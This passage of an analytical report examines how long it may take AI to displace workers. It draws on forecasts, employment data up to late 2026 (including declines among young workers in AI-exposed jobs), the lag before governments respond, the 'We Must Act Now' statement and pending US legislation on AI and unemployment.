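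A score above 0.35 marks an occupation as at risk but does not forecast job losses. Judges share the highest score, though Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their method ignores judges' constitutional protections. To estimate job losses, they assume that 10–30% of workers in at-risk occupations lose their positions within three years of crossing the threshold. For about 580,000 workers in the Bay Area, that gives 58,000 to 174,000 lost positions, but they admit that the percentages have no precedent. The scores also did not predict which occupations grew or shrank between 2023 and 2024. Gupta and Kumar attribute this to looking too early, which is possible, but the timing remains untested.

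### Forecasts by institutions and panels

Institutions usually predict how much change will happen by a certain date rather than the length of the lag before displacement. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute expects 11 million American workers to change occupation by 2035. Acemoglu expects slow displacement, but in his worst case unemployment triples within a decade. Tripling the recent American rate of 4.1% would bring it to about 12%, within the range that Amodei thought possible in one to five years.

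The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

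| Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About 9% of US workers | A decade | Workers displaced by AI |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 11 million US workers | By 2035 | People who change occupation |
| Acemoglu (worst case) | Unemployment triples | A decade | People without a job who are looking for one |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI exists | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AI capability |
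| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI exists | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | AI capability |

Goldman Sachs forecasts how many workers will be displaced over a decade, while Acemoglu's worst case is a rise in the unemployment rate, which counts only the people looking for work at one moment. That rise, from 4.1% to 12%, would add about 8% of the workforce to the unemployed. If 9% of workers lost their jobs at an even pace over a decade and each found another in four months, unemployment would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher at any time. For it to triple, nearly all of them would have to be still looking for work at the end of the decade. A similar number of people could therefore lose their jobs in a manageable transition and in Acemoglu's worst case.

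McKinsey's 11 million people are about 6.5% of the workforce, but they are not necessarily a subset of Goldman's 9%. A bank clerk who retrains as a fraud investigator at the same bank changes occupation without becoming unemployed. A clerk who loses her job and finds the same work elsewhere at two-thirds of the pay is displaced but stays in the same occupation. People also change occupations for many reasons unrelated to AI, so McKinsey's number means little without an estimate of how many would have changed occupations anyway.

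The forecasts also differ in how likely their authors think they are. Acemoglu's is a worst case, so one would expect it to be worse than a central estimate even if he agreed with Goldman Sachs about everything. The experts' date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. They give that an 80% chance, so the probability that AGI exists by 2050 is roughly 40%, not 50%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

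None of these forecasts gives the length of a grace period. The survey dates concern only its start, while the forecasts from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Acemoglu concern what happens to workers by a certain year. Subtracting one date from the other doesn't give the length either, because AI could displace 9% of workers long before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. The grace period has to be measured from when AI can do the work of that particular 9%. If they had all lost their jobs by 2036, it would be ten years if AI could already do their work in 2026, but only three if AI could not do it until 2033.

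## What employment data to the end of 2026 show

If AI has begun to displace people, employment data should show the losses, though not necessarily in the headline figures. A hiring freeze, for example, produces no benefit claims, and it does not raise unemployment if the people it shuts out find other work.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Large numbers of people out of work and looking | People who stop looking or take worse jobs |
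| First-time benefit claims | A wave of layoffs, within a week or two | Hiring freezes, and graduates who have never worked |
| Hiring and departures by age and occupation | Employers closing their entry-level posts | The reason they closed them |
| Announced layoffs | Employers' plans and the reasons they give | Cuts that nobody announces, and whether the reasons are true |
| Wages | Weaker demand for people who keep their jobs | The losses of people who no longer have one |

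Small effects also don't show up in national figures. If AI displaced half a million Americans in a year and each took four months to find work, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher, and it often changes by that much in a month.

### The national figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hotels, restaurants and bars lost the most jobs, followed by transport, warehousing and government, so the losses do not look like the start of a collapse in office work. They may not indicate much weakness in the wider job market either. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November* reports economists' estimates that the country now needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with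 its working-age population. It needed more than 150,000 a month in 2024, before retirements accelerated and immigration fell.

The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, partly because 178,000 people, about 0.1% of the workforce, left it that month. If most of them had been looking for work, their departure alone could explain the fall.

Unemployment claims are better evidence against a wave of layoffs. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports that 181,000 people filed first-time claims in the week of Thanksgiving, the fewest since 1969. The holiday lowered the number somewhat, but claims had been falling all year. The American workforce is about twice as large as it was in 1969, so a worker's chance of being laid off and filing a claim is much lower now.

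Hiring is weaker. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1% of their workers in September and hired the equivalent of 3.4%. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, which protects people who already have jobs but makes it hard for anyone else to get one. There were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person in October, but The Straits Times cites economists who think uncertainty, some of it about AI, is stopping companies from filling them.

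The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for displacement by tracking the mix of occupations, meaning each occupation's share of workers. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the mix would change even if every displaced clerk became a nurse and unemployment stayed the same. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable in the lab's first analysis, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This method should detect AI displacing most workers in a large occupation, but could easily miss a decline confined to its youngest workers.

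### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of harm concerns those young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help automate, then compared employment in each group since November 2022, separately for each age band.

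Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Only about half of that gap comes from an actual fall in employment, and the rest comes from growth in the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

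These figures also explain why the national statistics show little disruption. The exposed jobs employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so a shortfall of 21 percentage points in those jobs is about 12% of the age group's employment. Because this group makes up less than a tenth of employees in the sample, the missing jobs are at most about 1.2% of all employment in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

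Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This matches the early part of the sequence Amodei described to Axios, in which companies stop opening positions before they dismiss anyone.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. It grew by roughly half a percentage point a month until July 2025 and slightly more slowly after that. AI became far more capable over the same period, so if AI is causing the gap, the gap's growth is probably limited by something slower than AI's progress.

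It is uncertain whether AI is causing the fall in young workers' employment. The best evidence that it is comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in the same way where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Among workers over 40, the second kind of use was associated with slightly higher employment. Other possible causes, such as rising interest rates, would not obviously produce this pattern.

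The timing casts doubt on this explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year. Few employers could have replaced a junior analyst with the AI of early 2023. Some may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do later, but many technology companies were also correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic. That correction cannot fully explain the gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find it when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

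They also tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were otherwise alike. The table shows, in percentage points, how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
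| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Remote work, the explanation associated with the economists Lambert and Schindler, is plausible because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. A manager may prefer an experienced recruit if nobody will be in the office to train a beginner. When the payroll study adjusted for home working, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank by about 15% in one sample and 4% in the other. In these data, remote work is at most a small part of the explanation.

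Adjusting for education matters far more, removing half the gap in one sample and more than two-thirds in the other. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so AI itself may have weakened that demand, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the estimate from the sample that goes back to 2018 has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the unadjusted one.

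ADP's client data overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap the study found is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the study, describes the results as patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

### The graduates of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether unemployment among recent graduates was unusually high in the summer of 2026, as it should have been if employers were closing entry-level posts. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer enrolled. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared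 the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They then added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom the official rate leaves out. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where more of the work could be done remotely, which supports the remote-work explanation more than the payroll study does.

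Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and manages a café instead is missing from the payroll study's count of workers in exposed occupations, but she counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study. She may also earn less than she expected to, which neither result would show.

A household survey can also miss a moderate change in a group as narrow as recent graduates. In a hypothetical survey that reached 1,500 of them over a summer and found 8% unemployed, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, and wider for a comparison between two summers. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a rise of about a point in graduate unemployment.

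Canadian data suggest an even smaller role for AI. Between the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Young Canadians had trouble finding every kind of work, which suggests a cause broader than AI.

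The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, are gloomier. They estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The estimate depends heavily on that trend. The shortfall is about 4.5%, so it would disappear if the growth expected after 2019 were about 0.7 percentage points a year lower. The fall of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on a trend and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

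### People who lose their jobs, and people who keep them

Even a small number of layoffs can do serious damage if the people laid off struggle to find work. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find another job than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people.

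The official survey Mei used has no question about whether AI caused a job loss, so he had to infer it. According to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), he scored more than 15,000 displaced workers by how exposed their occupation was to AI, how widely their industry had adopted it, and whether their employer had abolished the position. He counted the 30% with the highest scores as probably displaced by AI. Before 2023 there was no significant difference between this group and the other displaced workers, which suggests that these occupations were not always harder to return to.

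But the method cannot show how many people AI displaced, because it would pick out 30% even if the true number were zero. Slow white-collar hiring could also lengthen the job search for everyone who lost a white-collar job, whatever the reason. The survey dates from January 2026, when hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 had been out of it for a full year, so the one-year figure is less certain than the extra month.

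If AI displaced 1% of the workforce every year, an extra month of unemployment for each displaced worker would raise the national unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That month would matter more to a family with only a few weeks' savings.

The evidence on pay is conflicting. The payroll study found that employment adjusted but base pay did not. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect on top earners. This is odd because most forecasters expect AI to affect office workers first. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises after the pandemic, so part of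 the slowdown may be a return to normal.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May attributed more cuts to AI that month than in any earlier one. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) gives the September figure. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) gives the November figure and a total of 142,393 for the year so far, from which the October figure can be calculated by subtraction.

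| Month in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The count of job cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October and then rose sixteenfold in a month because a few large companies dominate it, not because AI's ability to replace people changed that much. Marketplace reported that in November Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both linked sizeable cuts to AI, though not always explicitly. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, thought this could be a warning sign, because most companies blaming AI until then had been in technology.

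The announced cuts are also plans, which may take years to carry out. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, notes that Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. A company may also change its mind, or achieve most of a cut by not replacing people who leave.

Employers also have reasons to misstate the cause. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that is replacing people with AI may not say so, to avoid bad publicity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, thinks AI has been a convenient excuse and that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. An announcement is more convincing if it identifies the work that AI will do, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) advises employers to include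 this detail.

Even if every stated reason were true, the numbers would be small, since the year's total averages about 13,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.6 million actual layoffs. The count could overstate displacement because some stated reasons may be false, but it could also understate it because it leaves out most layoffs by small firms and all the graduates nobody hired.

### Delayed, not absent

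Goldman Sachs accepts that the layoffs did not come in 2026 and expects them later. According to Lichtenberg's November article, the bank predicts in its 2027 outlook one more year of low hiring and firing "before AI displacement begins to have a larger impact in subsequent years". Its economist Joseph Briggs, who produced the forecast that AI will displace about 9% of workers over a decade, argues that automation removes few jobs while the economy is healthy and many during a slowdown.

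A firm might wait for a recession to automate for several reasons:

1. While orders are strong, reorganising an office is expensive, because it interrupts profitable work.
2. When orders fall, the interruption costs less and the firm needs to save money.
3. The firm may have to lay people off anyway, so it has already accepted the severance payments and the damage to morale.
4. When orders return, it can give the extra work to AI instead of rehiring.

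Managers' personal motives may strengthen the effect. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that AI will change employment less than people fear. He lists reasons a manager might keep employees whom AI could replace, such as wanting someone to share the blame and not wanting to feel like a bad person. But a manager who can act on these motives in a good year may be unable to in a bad one, so Hanania's reasons are also compatible with Goldman's view.

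The argument draws on a historical pattern. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after each one. In the best-known account, *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all employment losses in routine occupations happened during downturns. They also found that the failure of these jobs to return could account for the slow recovery of total employment after recent American recessions.

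Critics question how much of this is due to technology. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out that many mid-skilled jobs are in volatile industries, which always shed workers in a recession. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reasoned that if technology caused jobless recoveries in the United States, it should cause them in other rich countries that use the same machines. They examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that, outside the United States, employment recoveries had not slowed, even in industries with a lot of routine work. The difference might exist because American employers can dismiss people more easily than many European ones can, but the American pattern could also have a cause other than technology.

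Another weakness of the argument for delay is that it requires firms to keep hiring people for work that AI could do. If firms simply didn't replace people who left, they would shrink without building up a large backlog of unnecessary jobs. In the payroll study, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. Employers had no need to add so many experienced workers if they were only waiting for an excuse to remove them. A backlog is more plausible in junior jobs, but employers have already cut hiring for those jobs without a recession.

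### How to tell a long grace period from a delayed shock

Low layoffs and steady employment in 2026 are to be expected whether displacement will take decades or will begin only when a recession comes. Employment would differ between the two cases after a downturn, once demand has recovered.

Suppose an occupation exposed to AI employs 100,000 people before a recession and 90,000 at the lowest point. Two years later, customers are buying as much of its work as before. If AI still cannot do the work, or firms have not reorganised to use it, firms have to rehire, and employment returns to about 100,000. If firms used the recession to hand the work to AI, employment stays at about 90,000 or keeps falling while output recovers. Comparing the occupation with others that usually lose as many jobs in recessions but have little exposure to AI would show whether the recovery was slow everywhere.

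Hiring gives an earlier sign of whether AI can replace experienced staff. If employers increasingly leave posts empty when such staff resign from exposed occupations, and the work still gets done, AI can probably replace them, and a recession could remove many more at once. If employers keep filling the posts, the backlog of jobs AI could replace is probably small.

Little displacement in 2027 would be consistent with Goldman's version, but that version would be hard to defend if displacement stayed as low in 2028 and 2029 despite a recession. Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027. Until one comes, the nearest substitute is a slump in a single industry that uses a lot of AI, which would show whether employers rehire when their customers return.

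## How much of the period governments could use

A government that waits for a recession to show whether AI has replaced people may lose years of preparation time. If the grace period lasts *G* years, noticing the problem takes *n* years, and passing a law and putting it into effect take *b* years, the usable window is *G* − *n* − *b* years. If the result is negative, help arrives too late for the first people who needed it.

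In the invented occupation, AI can do the work in 2028, and employment is down 10% by 2033 and 50% by 2040. Suppose a support programme takes four years to legislate and build, and the 10% loss appears in official statistics in 2034.

| Work on the programme begins | Programme is ready | Compared with the 10% loss (2033) | Compared with the 50% loss (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, when AI can do the work | 2032 | 1 year early | 8 years early |
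| 2030, when AI undercuts the wage | 2034 | 1 year late | 6 years early |
| 2034, when the loss appears in statistics | 2038 | 5 years late | 2 years early |

To be ready by 2033, the government has to start by 2029. AI still costs more than the workers in 2029, so employers have little reason to replace anyone, and supporters of the programme have no job losses to point to. A programme started in 2034 would be ready in 2038. If employment falls steadily between 2033 and 2040, about 39% of the jobs would be gone by then, but the programme would still be in place for everyone who loses work after that.

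For robots, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay into the time until officials can see the effects, the time until they respond, and the time until support reaches workers. Only a step such as an enforceable rule or a funded programme counts as a response; a public statement does not. Officials may be slow to see the effects because employment statistics record whether people have jobs, not which tasks they do. In Liu's example, robots take over transport inside a warehouse while people keep picking and packing, and the workers' hours or pay may fall without a mass layoff.

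Officials who want to track the occupations most exposed to AI also have to identify them. In Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, compares five measures of exposure and finds they differ most on the jobs people usually consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

### From a law to the first payment

American programmes have taken anywhere from two weeks to seven years to get from a signed law to the first person helped.

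| Programme | Law signed | First help | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | August 1935 | January 1940 (monthly benefits) | Over 4 years |
| Pandemic payments | March 2020 | April 2020 | About 2 weeks |
| Retraining and aid for workers displaced by imports | October 1962 | 1969 | About 7 years |

To pay Social Security pensions, the government had to register tens of millions of workers and start collecting a payroll tax. Part of the delay was deliberate, because workers earned their pensions by paying in first. The original law did not allow monthly benefits until 1942, but in 1939 Congress chose an earlier date.

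The pandemic payments arrived quickly because the tax agency already knew most people's incomes and many people's bank details. People whose details it lacked often waited weeks longer. Congress also passed the law quickly because the emergency was obvious, with restaurants and schools closing in the same week. A government could use the same tax records to pay people displaced by AI, but a slow fall in hiring would not create the same urgency.

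The programme for workers displaced by imports, later called Trade Adjustment Assistance, was slow because officials had to find that a tariff cut had caused the job loss. The test was so strict that they approved no group of workers for seven years. After approval, a retraining course may take another year or two.

AI could speed up some of this work, such as writing the software for a new benefit, but it could not shorten waiting periods that the law requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the pandemic. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

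### Which policies would act in time

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models what delay costs when displacement feeds on itself. Firms that replace workers with AI reduce the total paid in wages, so people buy less from other firms. Those firms' profits shrink, and they cut costs by using more AI. The depth of the resulting crisis is proportional to

max(0, Δ*s* − τ(*t* − ℓ)).

Here Δ*s* is how far the labour share has fallen by time *t*, τ is the size of government transfers, and ℓ is the policy lag in years. Today's transfers are based on conditions ℓ years ago. There is no crisis if transfers always keep up with the fall in the labour share.

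Suppose the labour share falls by two percentage points a year, and the government eventually replaces every lost point. With a lag of six months, transfers are always one point of national income short. With a lag of three years they are six points short, and the shortfall grows if displacement accelerates. (The numbers are for illustration.)

The paper assumes a different lag for each kind of policy:

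| Policy | Assumed lag |
|---|---|
| Automatic stabilisers (existing benefits and taxes that adjust without a new law) | 0 to 6 months |
| Monetary policy, such as interest rate cuts | 1 to 6 months |
| New transfers and tax changes | 1 to 3 years |
| Retraining, shorter working weeks and similar reforms | 3 to 10 years |

It concludes that if AI capability grows by more than 20% a year, only monetary policy and automatic stabilisers act soon enough to affect the start of the crisis. New transfers and retraining could still make the crisis shorter and less severe. The fast policies do the least to address its cause. Cheaper borrowing can keep people spending, but it doesn't give an employer a reason to hire a person for work that AI does for less.

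The conclusion depends on how fast firms adopt AI. The paper's adoption curve has a steepness of 2, so by the logistic formula adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 2.2 years. The curve that Gupta and Kumar fitted to McKinsey's surveys implies about 18 years, long enough for new transfers and most retraining programmes. The paper is also presented as a stress test, not a forecast. In 2,000 simulations with randomly varied assumptions, the median outcome was benign, and about 14% produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%.

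The assumed lags have no cited sources, and the historical cases fit them only loosely. Import-related retraining took seven years, within the assumed range. Social Security took longer than the three years allowed for new transfers, while the pandemic payments took far less than one year. The payments weaken the claim that new transfers must arrive too late, at least when the government can use existing records.

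Automatic stabilisers may also do less than their short lag suggests. *AI Is Changing Work*, an advocacy article in Common Dreams, reports that only about one in four unemployed Americans receives unemployment benefits. Latina Lista (2026) reports that benefits in several states run out after 12 to 16 weeks. Most new graduates shut out by a hiring freeze would get no unemployment benefits.

### "We Must Act Now"

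On 13 July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers called for preparation to begin before the evidence is complete. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names the organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Their statement makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It could displace workers on a large scale and also greatly raise living standards.
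3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it came out. Two days later, there were nearly 2,000 signatories, including economists with views as different as Paul Krugman's and Tyler Cowen's, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

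The signatures are weak evidence that the grace period will be short. The first two claims are only about what "may" or "could" happen, so someone who puts the chance of rapid displacement at 10% can sign as readily as someone who puts it at 90%.

Korinek, who is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, goes further than the statement. He points out that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, and says they may have only a few years to adapt to AI. The comparison shows why the question matters, but it doesn't settle whether AI will leave less time than electricity did, which is the main point in dispute. His advice not to wait for certainty is better supported, since a four-year programme has to start at least four years before people need it.

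Critics objected that the statement names no policies. Noah Smith writes in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (Noahpinion) that he declined to sign because the organisers might later propose policies he opposed, and readers would assume he supported them. He suspects the call to steer AI came from Acemoglu, who has said he helped revise the text before signing it. Axios suggests that the vagueness made such broad agreement possible.

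### Whether to act before the evidence

Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and others think intervening before there is evidence of harm would do harm. If people and AI work together for the 10 to 20 years he expects, governments may have time to watch and respond. But in the invented occupation, a government that started late would take six years to notice a loss and four to build a programme, using up all ten years at the low end of his range.

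John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the idea of policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He is glad that nobody steered the development of the steam engine, and he blames those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

Smith objects that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but demand for them then boomed. Smith expects that a panel of experts choosing which AI research to encourage would reward and punish inventors more or less at random. He also notes that employment rates for young and middle-aged Americans are about the same as before ChatGPT, and thinks that doing nothing about AI's economic effects may be best. *Why I Didn't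 Sign the AI Open Letter*, from the newsletter geekway, adds that existing institutions may be able to cope.

Acemoglu replies that steering is urgent because companies pursuing AGI are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work. He may be right about their aim, but that doesn't explain how a government would know which research to support.

The argument for acting early is stronger for measures that don't interfere with the technology. Smith's own reasoning supports such measures. If nobody can predict whether AI will replace workers, nobody can be confident that it won't, which is a reason to have insurance. A government could collect better data, or pass a law now that increases benefits only if unemployment rises. If displacement never comes, the data would have cost little, and the extra benefits would be paid only in an ordinary recession, when people would need them anyway.

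A measure that costs *C* and prevents *S* of harm if displacement comes is worth having when the chance of displacement is above *C*/*S*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1 billion payment system would prevent $50 billion of harm from displacement. It would be worth building if the chance of displacement were above 2%. A rule that prevented the same harm but cost $30 billion in lost economic growth would be worth adopting only if the chance were above 60%. People who disagree about the chance of displacement can therefore agree on the payment system and still disagree about the rule.

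Liu relates this dispute to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and harder to control afterwards. A benefit with a trigger partly avoids the dilemma, because legislators can settle the rules early and spend the money only if the trigger is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour agreeing on triggers in advance. They worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. One possible signal they suggest is the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' work.

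### What was law and what was pending in December 2026

The United States already has a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Extended Benefits, created in 1970, adds 13 weeks of payments, or up to 20 in some states. Its main triggers also require unemployment to be well above its level in one or both of the previous two years. That requirement suits recessions, because they are temporary. If AI raised unemployment to 9% and kept it there, the extra weeks could stop after two or three years because unemployment was no longer rising.

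Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would go further. For example, it would provide up to 52 weeks of benefits if unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

A trigger that high could miss a lot of displacement. In the earlier example, where AI spreads through firms in five years and displaces 15% of workers, unemployment rises by at most 3.3 percentage points if people take a year to find work. That would bring it from November's 4.0% to 7.3%, so millions of people would lose their jobs without setting off the 8.5% trigger. A lower threshold would catch this case but would also trigger payments more often in ordinary recessions, so it would cost more.

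The table gives the status of the main measures that would provide data or respond to unemployment.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | Adds weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment is high | Law since 1970 |
| California AI-Unemployment Tracker | Publishes trends based on benefit claims | Announced by June 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Requires yearly employer reports on AI and jobs | Passed the legislature in June 2026, then went to the governor for a decision |
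| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Requires quarterly reports from major companies and federal agencies | Introduced in November 2025, stalled by October 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Creates a federal database from voluntary reports | Introduced in spring 2026 |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Taxes AI use at a rate that rises with unemployment, to pay for new jobs | Introduced in August 2026 |
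| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Lengthens benefits when unemployment is high | Introduced in October 2026 |

The federal bills had little time left in December, because any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays a New York Times report, attributes the lack of progress partly to Republicans following President Trump's hands-off approach to AI. Data collection has wider support. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers of the voluntary database. The White House's non-binding framework of March 2026 also recommends more federal tracking of AI's effects on work, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

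New York's bill would fill the most obvious gap in the data. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) says the bill would require companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, to estimate how many people AI had displaced and how many posts they had left empty because of it. The federal clarity bill would also count unfilled posts, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related job cuts*. California's tracker relies on benefit claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), but such claims cannot show posts left empty.

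But the New York reports would be slow. Companies would report each year's figures by 1 March of the following year, so the state might not learn of a job lost in January 2027 until fourteen months later. California's claims data could show a wave of layoffs within weeks, so the two systems would work best together.

The bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026) explains that she must act by the end of the year on bills the legislature sends her. An earlier version of the bill would also have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor removed the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go.

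### Whether influence depends on work

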